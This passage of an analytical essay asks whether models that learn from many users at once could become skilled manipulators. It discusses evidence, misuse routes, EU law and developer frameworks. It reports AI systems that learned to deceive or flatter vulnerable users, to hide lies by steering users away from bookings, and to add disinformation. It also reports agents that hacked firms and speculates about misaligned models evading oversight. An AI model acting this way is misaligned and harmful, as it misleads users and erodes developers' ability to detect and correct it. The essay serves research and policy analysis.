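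Telling the groups apart may be harder with real people. In the same example, encouragement increases the expected reward only when a user is more likely than not to belong to the 2%, so a clue would have to be more than 49 times as common among vulnerable users as among the rest. Such clues were easy to find in the simulation because a language model had written the vulnerable users' backgrounds to suggest that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The targeting persisted when the researchers removed the explicit hints of gullibility, but real users do not divide neatly into two types. However, a chatbot that remembers months of someone's conversations would have many more clues to combine.

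The safeguards that Williams and colleagues tried worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence. They also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer users away from making them, which is harder to detect.

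The main weakness of these experiments is that the researchers designed users who rewarded harmful answers, so it is not very surprising that the model learned to give them. The experiments are more informative about how quickly training overcame the model's earlier safety training and how selectively the model behaved afterwards. They are also weak evidence about deception that builds over many exchanges. When the researchers tried to train over as many as ten exchanges, training became unstable and the model was not much more harmful than one trained over one or two.

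### Competing for an audience

Other rewards have the same problem as ratings. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small open models compete to write the sales pitch, campaign message or social media post that a simulated audience preferred. They trained each model on the winning messages, and in a second version also on the audience's comments. In both versions, they told the models to stay truthful. The table shows how often another model, GPT-4o, found false or misleading content in the models' messages.

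| Content | Model | Before training | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| | Llama | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | Qwen | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| | Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Qwen | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| | Llama | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

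El and Zou emphasise relative changes. For example, they report a 188.6% increase in disinformation, from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms, but even a small percentage would mean a great many false posts if millions of copies were writing them.

The results also only partly support the "bargain" of the title, in which models give up honesty for success. After training, Qwen's sales pitches beat its old ones only about 50% of the time, yet it misrepresented products more often. Llama's social media posts won more often and contained less disinformation. Competition seems to make dishonesty more likely but not necessary, much as false claims added little to persuasion on ordinary political issues.

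In one test with real people, El and Zou showed participants pairs of product descriptions by Llama, one written before training and one after, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants preferred the newer description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. The simulated customers had preferred it 55.9% of the time. If simulated people generally predict real people's preferences this well, a developer could give a model much of its practice without live conversations, and a million deployed copies would matter less than Steinhardt supposed. But the participants only stated a preference and spent no money, and reading a product description is much simpler than a conversation in which the other person can object.

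### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a milder version of the same problem among real users. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model much more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not measure the ratings' effect separately, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the flattery they caused.

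OpenAI's checks before release failed to catch the problem. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the automatic tests looked good and users in a small A/B test liked the new version. OpenAI followed the users' preference, a decision it later called wrong. Its pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy. The A/B test could not make up for this, because it measured much the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded, so flattery that pleased users would look like an improvement.

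OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day. It acted quickly partly because the flattery was easy to notice. A model that behaved badly with only 2% of its users, like the one in the 2024 simulation, might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. The change should help with lies that users eventually discover, such as a false claim that a flight is booked. It would help less with successful manipulation, because people who never realise a chatbot has misled them may stay satisfied with it for years.

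### Recommendation algorithms

Recommendation algorithms have been learning from millions of people at once for much longer than chatbots have. They choose the posts and videos in someone's feed and adjust to what people click on and watch. Transformer describes them as a partial example of AI that keeps learning after release. Williams and colleagues note that companies train them in a similar cycle, where they release a system, record users' reactions and retrain it. They also cite earlier studies in which recommenders trained on feedback developed an incentive to influence users in harmful ways. For example, if outraged people click more predictably than calm ones, a system rewarded for clicks could do better by making people outraged.

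Field experiments have found smaller effects on beliefs than this incentive might suggest. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones around the 2020 US election. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms, with no detectable change in their political polarisation. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) spent ten days changing how many hostile political posts people saw on X. This shifted people's feelings towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

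These results fit the signals that the algorithms learn from. Systems with enormous amounts of human feedback have become good at holding attention, which companies measure constantly. There is much less sign that they have become good at instilling particular beliefs, which companies rarely measure. The comparison is limited, though, because three months with a different feed may not undo the effects of several years, and the participants' friends were still using the algorithm. A recommender also has to choose from what other people have posted, whereas a chatbot can write a message for one person and answer their objections.

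### Willing users and wary strangers

A model that learned to influence its own users might be much less effective with other people. People usually open a chatbot because they want something from it, and those who dislike its manner can leave. Suppose 100 people try an AI companion that flatters them constantly. Sixty find this off-putting and leave within a week, while 40 enjoy it and stay. Almost all the feedback then comes from the 40 who stayed, so flattery appears to work on nearly everyone, even though it would fail with most strangers.

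The evidence on whether manipulation carries over from one setting to another is mixed. In the 2024 simulations, harmful habits that a model learned in one setting often appeared in others, but all those settings involved users who had come to the model for help. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compared models in six environments where several AI agents interact, and found that manipulation was not a stable trait of a model. The strongest influence on the manipulating agent's behaviour could be its instructions in some tasks and was the difficulty of the task in others. Akbulut and colleagues likewise found that success at manipulating people varied by subject and country. None of these studies tested whether a model that had practised on trusting users could then win over people with a reason to distrust it.

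Tactics may also become less effective as people learn to recognize them. A con artist can repeat a trick for years because it is new to each victim. But if copies with identical weights all adopt the same tactic, it becomes common almost at once. A million copies could hold about 240 million conversations a day, so a line used in 1% of them would appear 2.4 million times a day. Users would tell each other about the line, journalists would write about it, and it would probably stop working as well, as happens with scam emails.

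A developer that updated its model often could replace a tactic as soon as it began to fail. It would also have the results of millions of conversations, while each user would know only their own. Users who learned to distrust one phrase would be protected only until the model found another, but a general habit of checking advice with someone else would be much harder to get around. Tomaino's experiments suggest that people may not be protected just by knowing that they are dealing with an AI.

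### Payments and convictions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. Their claim is about AI research, where systems have improved rapidly on problems with a clear test of success, but expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. The same distinction helps identify which kinds of manipulation a model could most easily learn, although the paper does not discuss manipulation.

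The developer can easily check whether someone has made a payment, clicked a link, signed a petition or been tricked into revealing a password. Checking what someone believes is much harder. People may not answer honestly when asked, and a change of opinion can disappear within months, as most of it did in the study of AI and expert persuaders. Votes are even harder to check because the ballot is secret. Public records in the United States show whether someone voted but not whom they chose.

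Convictions can be measured, however. A company or government could pay for before-and-after ratings like those behind Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model, on a much larger scale. At £2 a participant, a million rated conversations would cost £2 million, which is little compared with the budget of a national election campaign in the United States. But the participants would know they were in a study, and people who agree to discuss politics for money may respond differently from people who have opened a chatbot to plan a holiday. The developer would also need to question the participants again months later to find out which changes had lasted.

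The con artist analogy is therefore strongest for fraud and high-pressure selling, where success produces a quick, visible result. It is weaker for Steinhardt's claim that GPT2030 could sway public opinion, and weakest for news articles, where the only feedback may be that someone clicked or shared. Many people share articles they already agree with, so a model that learned from shares could become very good at pleasing one side without changing any reader's mind.

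## Who could misuse such a system and what stands in the way

Steinhardt's seventh premise is that someone would misuse a model's skill at manipulation. Those who might do so differ in what they control. An operator, either the company that runs the model or a state that can command the company, controls the weights, the users and the reward. Customers who adapt a private copy and people who download an open model have only their own conversations to learn from. An outsider controls only what they type into a model that other people share.

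Steinhardt describes two harms: manipulating individuals in conversation and writing articles to sway public opinion. Anyone with a language model can already produce messages and articles cheaply, so parallel learning adds to the danger only if it does something that producing more text would not.

### The operator

Without any parallel learning, an operator can start manipulating people by adding a sentence to the hidden instructions that every copy receives. From the next reply, the model will promote a product or a candidate to all its users. In the eight-week field experiment on basic income, hidden instructions of this kind had little or no effect, but even a small shift could decide a close election.

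Learning could make those instructions more effective. An operator could try different approaches in millions of conversations, measure which ones worked with which users, and train every copy on the results. Adding more text would not work as well, since people in the experiment who received more hidden arguments were no more persuaded. A customer could not learn on the same scale, because only the operator has everyone's conversations and can link them to what users do later.

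An operator also has its users' trust. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that evolution should have left no easy way for an untrusted party to manipulate a person, because people whom strangers could talk into anything would have fared badly. The argument is weaker for a chatbot that someone has come to trust after consulting it every day for a year.

Large companies have a lot to lose from outright fraud, which leaves victims and payment records. They are more likely to use high-pressure selling or tactics that keep people from cancelling a subscription. A state could link conversations to police or surveillance records and find out, for example, whether a user later attended a protest. This would give it better feedback on political persuasion than any company has, although it still wouldn't reveal what people privately believe.

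Parallel learning gives the operator less of an advantage with articles, because clicks and shares are weak evidence of whether a reader changed their mind. Control over what people can read probably does more to sway public opinion than a model with thousands of years of practice. A government that owns the newspapers can print the same article in all of them, even one that is not very persuasive.

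### Customers and private copies

Customers start with whatever skill the model's weights contain. If an operator's pooled updates had made its model more persuasive, a fraudster who rented the model would benefit without having collected any experience. A downloaded copy would keep the skill it had at release but improve only if its new owner trained it.

A criminal group with private copies might still get enough practice for fraud to create a small version of Steinhardt's con artist without the operator's help. If its copies held 10,000 conversations a day, they would hold 3.65 million in a year, 1,000 times as many as a fraudster who talks to ten people a day. GPT2030's million copies would hold about 66 times as many conversations in a day as the group's copies would in a year, but the group would know who had paid.

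However, the group might not find the training worthwhile. If 1% of its 10,000 daily conversations end in a payment, it has 100 victims a day. Training that raised the rate to 1.2% would add 20 more, but so would using the original model to hold 12,000 conversations a day. When text costs almost nothing, holding more conversations is usually easier than making the model more persuasive. Persuasiveness matters more when extra conversations would attract attention, or when there are few suitable targets, such as executives who can authorise large transfers. With few targets, though, the group also has few results to train the model on.

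Political customers have a similar choice. A campaign can generate 50 versions of an advertisement, show each to a sample of voters and keep the ones that attract donations. It can also test articles this way and keep the ones that get shared. This is ordinary A/B testing, which doesn't change the model's weights, and AI helps mainly by making the versions cheap to produce. A campaign that wanted to train a model to change people's convictions would have to pay for surveys and could learn only from its own results.

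### Corrupting a shared model

When a developer trains a shared model on its users' conversations, those users influence what the model becomes, and Patel warns that some may try to do so dishonestly. Unlike the other two routes, this one requires the model to learn from users, because nobody can change frozen weights by talking to the model.

An outsider would not gain a skilled manipulator by sending the model messages, because they don't choose the reward and can't easily tell whether an update used their messages. At most, they might make the model more likely to repeat a false claim or recommend a particular service. The model could then send users to a fraudulent company. Honest writers who use the model for research could also repeat the false claim in articles under their own names, which would make it hard to trace.

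Averaging across users gives some protection, because ten thousand coordinated accounts would be less than 0.001% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. They would have more influence on subjects that few other people discuss. A slower way to try to influence a model is to publish thousands of false articles and wait for developers to collect them for pre-training. Frequent pooled updates could shorten the wait from months to hours.

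### Documented operations and advertising

The influence operations and scams that AI companies have disclosed mostly used AI to write text cheaply and manage accounts. In April 2025, Anthropic described a business that sold political influence and used Claude to run more than 100 fake social media accounts. Claude wrote comments and decided when each account should like, share or reply to other people's posts. The fake accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones but produced no viral posts. That August, Anthropic reported that a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users was helping romance scammers write emotionally convincing messages.

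OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024 for breaking its rules. It also estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to carry them out.

American political campaigns were openly using AI-made video more than a year before the midterm elections of November 2026. In October 2025, the Republican committee for Senate races released an advertisement with a fabricated video of Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, speaking words he had said to a reporter. The same month, Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York posted and then deleted an AI-made video attacking his opponent, Zohran Mamdani. In both videos, AI replaced actors and film crews, and neither required a model that learns from its audience.

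There is no sign that anyone in these cases pooled what a model had learned from its targets. The influence business, for example, gave instructions to a rented model whose weights it could not change. But disclosures like these would probably miss the cases that matter most for Steinhardt's argument. An AI company can monitor its own customers but not people who run downloaded weights, and a company or state that misused its own model probably wouldn't announce it.

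Goldstein and Sastry, researchers at Georgetown University and OpenAI, recommend asking separately whether an AI system could serve a malicious purpose, how well it would perform, and whether anyone is using it that way. There is at least some evidence on all three questions for influence operations that use ordinary models. But for manipulation that relies on pooled learning, only the first question has a reasonably firm answer, which is that the technique could work in principle.

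### Controls on each route

No single control covers the operator, the customer and the outsider. The table shows how far each of the main ones reaches.

| Control | Operator | Customer or private copy | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulative practices | Covers companies that serve the EU, with an exception for national security | Covers them, but fraudsters already break the law | Little effect |
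| Developers' safety frameworks | The operator writes and applies its own | Main target | Some protection through security measures |
| Usage policies | No effect | Apply to rented models, hard to enforce on downloaded ones | The developer can close accounts |
| Consent to training | Limits the experience it can collect | Little effect | Little effect, since attackers would consent |
| Checks before each update | Effective only if someone independent takes part | No effect on private training | Main defence |

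The operator has the most to gain from parallel learning, and it also writes or applies most of the controls. The only other limits on it are the law, users' refusal of consent, competition, and the risk that an employee will reveal what it is doing.

### The European Union's ban on manipulation

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned certain manipulative practices since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the main ban, in Article 5(1)(a), into four conditions:

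1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. As a result, people make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

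All four conditions must hold, and there must be a plausible causal link between the technique, the decision and the harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social and economic situation. Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Fraud fits these conditions well. In its overview *Prohibited practices*, the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur gives the example of AI systems that target older people with deceptive offers and scams. But fraud was already illegal, and a criminal group outside the EU has little reason to fear another law.

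The ban could do more to restrain a company whose model has learned to manipulate users. Suppose a companion app rewards its model for keeping subscribers, and the model learns to tell lonely users that it will suffer if they leave. The company could argue that it never chose this tactic. But the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The Commission's guidelines likewise cover techniques that "objectively aim" to undermine people's free choice, and do not require an intention to cause harm. A regulator would still have to prove significant harm, which is difficult if each user has lost only a few months' subscription fees.

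The ban does not cover most articles meant to sway opinion. A one-sided article made up of true statements may not use a manipulative technique at all. If an article is deceptive, a regulator would still have to connect it to readers' decisions and then to significant harm, although each reader may have changed their mind only slightly. Under the guidelines, regulators should also interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high. Akbulut and colleagues note that small harms to individuals could add up to large-scale harm to society, which is one reason their tests also count outcomes that fall short of "significant harm".

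The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act's exception for national security also applies to its bans. The Act may therefore not restrain a state that directs a chatbot company in the name of security. Data-protection law applies alongside the Act, and a company needs a legal basis for processing personal conversations even if it doesn't use them to manipulate anyone.

### Enforcement in 2026

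National authorities enforce the bans, either on their own initiative or after a complaint. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may submit one. Enforcement therefore depends on someone noticing the manipulation, and a user whom a chatbot has misled may never realize it.

The Commission also supervises the developers of the most capable models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission counts harmful manipulation among the "systemic risks" under the new rules, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026). It is adding 38 people to its AI Office, may interview company staff during investigations, and has opened a confidential channel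 for whistleblowers. The interviews and the whistleblower channel could be especially useful against an operator, because an engineer told to reward a model for misleading people would know long before any user did.

Enforcement has so far focused on problems other than manipulation. The Act's first enforcement test concerns safety incidents at AI companies, according to the headline of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms, and that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers this. Several European regulators, including the Commission, have also opened formal investigations into AI-generated sexualised images, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

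A set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus followed the same priorities. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 and added two bans to Article 5, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The bans cover AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and apps that make fake nude images of real people. Both harms produce images that investigators can examine, whereas manipulation in private conversations usually leaves only a transcript that the company holds.

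The amendments did not delay the Act's requirements for companies to disclose that a chatbot is an AI and to label deepfakes. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that these requirements have applied to newly launched systems since 2 August 2026. Labels help against impersonation, including many scams, but Tomaino's experiments suggest that they do much less against manipulation by a chatbot that people already know is an AI.

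### Developers' frameworks

Some developers have published frameworks that commit them to test their models for dangerous capabilities and add safeguards when a model reaches a set threshold. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework in September 2025. The current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets the threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and could reasonably cause additional severe harm as a result. The company calls this level exploratory and may change it substantially.

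A model that reached the threshold would need protection against theft, including by insiders and well-resourced criminals. Google DeepMind does not recommend the strictest security, because it expects manipulation to cause harm fairly slowly and thinks society can defend itself. That reasoning is sensible for a stolen model with fixed weights but weaker for one that updates every day, since society would have to adapt to tactics that kept changing.

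The framework's main weakness for Steinhardt's scenario is its definition of misuse, which covers "threat actors" who use a deployed or stolen model to cause harm. Google DeepMind considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by its staff. These measures could stop an engineer from secretly changing the reward, but they would not stop a decision by the company's leaders. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis published on Substack, calls the latest version an improvement but notes that it still relies on the company's own judgment, with limited outside accountability.

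In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). The framework had originally tracked persuasion as one of four main risks, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and autonomous models. The most dangerous level described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI said it would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would therefore stop assessing models for persuasion and manipulation before releasing them.

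OpenAI's framework now covers risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Persuasion probably fits the last condition worst, because opinions change gradually and can change back. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical essay, accepts that much of the response to persuasion has to come from society but argues that OpenAI should still track the risk.

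Harmful manipulation has since returned as a named risk in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with laws in California and the EU. The document sets out three tiers of capability for hacking and for biological weapons but none for manipulation, and OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess that risk. It believes monitoring a released model is often better than testing it before release.

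There is a good argument for OpenAI's monitoring when the culprit is a customer. An influence operation may consist of thousands of requests for harmless-looking comments, and the company can see the pattern only by looking across many accounts. No test of the model before release could reveal it. But the company can't monitor a model whose weights people have downloaded and run themselves, and monitoring doesn't protect against misuse by the company itself. It also can't replace testing before release if the concern is that the model itself has become much better at manipulating people.

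### Usage policies and consent

Usage policies are the most direct control on customers, but models don't always follow them. OpenAI restricts the use of its products for political campaigning, yet in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, chatbots agreed to every request to argue for policies on issues such as immigration. Refusing would be hard to justify in most of those cases, because a student preparing for a debate and a paid propagandist may type the same words and then use the answer differently.

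Consent to training affects only how much experience the operator can collect. If half of a chatbot's users opted out, the model could still learn from the other half, and a million conversations would be more than enough to find a tactic that works on many people. Opting out would not protect users from that tactic, because the updated model talks to everyone. Consent would be a stronger control if companies had to ask separately for permission to train on whether a model had changed someone's mind or behaviour. When users give general permission to "improve the model", they aren't told which behaviour the developer intends to reward.

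### Testing a model that keeps changing

Testing a model before release makes sense if the developer then leaves it unchanged. If the weights change every day, a test on Monday covers a model that is no longer in use on Tuesday. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel argues that the moment between training and deployment will stop being meaningful. *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a keynote at a 2025 conference on lifelong learning, makes a similar point about research methods, many of which assume a single static model.

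Developers can test for manipulation with automated tests or with tests on people, but neither is well suited to daily updates. Tests on people are slow. Automated tests are fast enough, and OpenAI has built a growing set of them for other risks because it now improves models more often. For manipulation, a program can count manipulative cues, but Akbulut and colleagues found that this count does not reliably predict how much a model influences people, so it cannot replace tests on people.

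Tests on people measure the right thing but need large numbers of participants. Suppose a developer wants to know whether an update has made its model one point more persuasive on a 100-point scale. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed per version is

n ≈ 16 × (σ / d)²

where σ is the standard deviation of people's changes in opinion and d is the difference the developer wants to detect. If σ is 25 points and d is 1, each version needs 10,000 people, or 20,000 for a comparison. Testing every daily update would take 7.3 million participants a year. Four comparisons a year would take 80,000.

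Even then, the daily tests would miss gradual change. If each day's update made the model 0.05 points more persuasive, tests of this size would not detect the difference from one day to the next, but after 90 days the increase would total 4.5 points. That is nearly half the average effect of a conversation in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

Google DeepMind's framework partly avoids this problem by comparing each new version with the last one that received a full assessment. But Google DeepMind makes the comparison when a round of post-training ends, and a model that learns continually may have no such end point. The comparison also relies partly on benchmarks of general ability. A model could learn from its users which kinds of flattery work without getting better at mathematics or coding, so its benchmark scores might not trigger a new assessment.

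The law has similar difficulties. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that the AI Act does not apply to development or most testing before release. A model that trains on live conversations is in development and on the market at the same time. The ban on manipulation should still cover the version that people are using, because the German regulator's overview says "use" includes any moment after release. The next version may be exempt until it replaces the current one a few hours later.

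Another part of the Act covers existing high-risk systems, a legal category that includes some medical devices. These systems must meet new requirements only if their design changes substantially. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the law does not define "substantial". It is therefore unclear whether 365 small updates would count as one large change.

### Periodic inspections and the timing of regulation

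Patel proposes that governments that want to check AI developers should inspect them for risks every month or quarter instead of treating release as a special moment. He also thinks it would be a mistake to write a detailed safety regime into law now, because nobody knows what the technology will look like in a year, and a law based on today's models could entrench methods that no longer work.

Quarterly inspections would be practical, but a model updated daily would go through about 90 versions between them. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic version of GPT-4o three days after release, and a quarterly inspection would almost certainly have missed it. A company that knew the inspection date could also stop any manipulation for the week of the inspection.

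Inspectors could reduce both problems by requiring companies to save every version and a record of what each update rewarded. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, so 90 versions would need about 180 terabytes, which is cheap for a company that runs data centres. The record of rewards might be even more useful than the saved models, because inspectors could use it to find out if a company had started to reward its model for changing users' votes, without running an experiment on thousands of people.

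In 2023 Steinhardt argued for preparing early, writing that it was "better to be surprised now" than in seven years, when the system would already be in use. Delay would also make regulation harder. Companies that had come to depend on learning from users would resist limits on it, and customers might find it expensive to switch to a model that learned differently. Developers would have trouble removing what a model had already learned from people who had not properly consented.

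These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of rules. Patel's objection is strong against a law that prescribes particular tests at a particular moment, but much weaker against a ban on harmful manipulation, which applies however often the weights change. His proposal also needs some early legislation, since inspectors can't examine saved versions unless the law requires companies to keep them. Lawmakers could establish the ban and the inspectors' powers now and leave the choice of tests to people who can revise it every year.

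### A model with ends of its own

All the misuse discussed so far starts with a person or organisation that wants to manipulate someone. In a comment on Steinhardt's forecast, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, called the lack of any discussion of misalignment conspicuous. A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Kokotajlo expected GPT2030 to understand its own situation, think strategically and pursue goals, at least when connected to the right tools. He asked why such a model would not be a powerful adversary of humanity. Possible answers are that it would follow benign instructions, that its training would make it reliably safe, or that it would be hostile but too limited to do lasting damage. Steinhardt did not argue for any of these in his post.

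The objection is right about the omission, because parallel learning would matter a great deal in such a case. A human conspirator has to recruit others, any of whom may refuse or confess. Copies with identical weights would tend to share the same goal from the start, and a pooled update could give all of them whatever any one had learned about winning people's trust. But the developer could also correct every copy with one update, if it had noticed the problem and the model had not persuaded anyone to leave it unchanged.

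Kokotajlo worries that a model might manipulate people even when nobody rewarded it for doing so, because manipulation served some other goal. This differs from the unintended manipulation in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, where the model flattered or misled users because training had rewarded it for their approval. Kokotajlo's comment gives reasons to take this possibility seriously, but no evidence that GPT2030 would have a goal that led it to manipulate people.

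Existing controls are poorly suited to a model that manipulates people on its own initiative. Usage policies restrict what customers do, and consent forms are agreements between people and companies. Google DeepMind's framework lists harmful manipulation only as a form of misuse. It handles misalignment separately, through a threshold for models that can understand their situation and evade oversight well enough to undermine human control. A model that gained influence by persuading its own developers would involve both risks, and a test designed for either one might miss it.

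Steinhardt addressed part of the gap later in 2023 in *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives*, whose scenarios include misalignment as well as misuse. In one, a model develops an overriding drive to acquire information, which leads it to gather resources, hack other systems and disrupt critical infrastructure.
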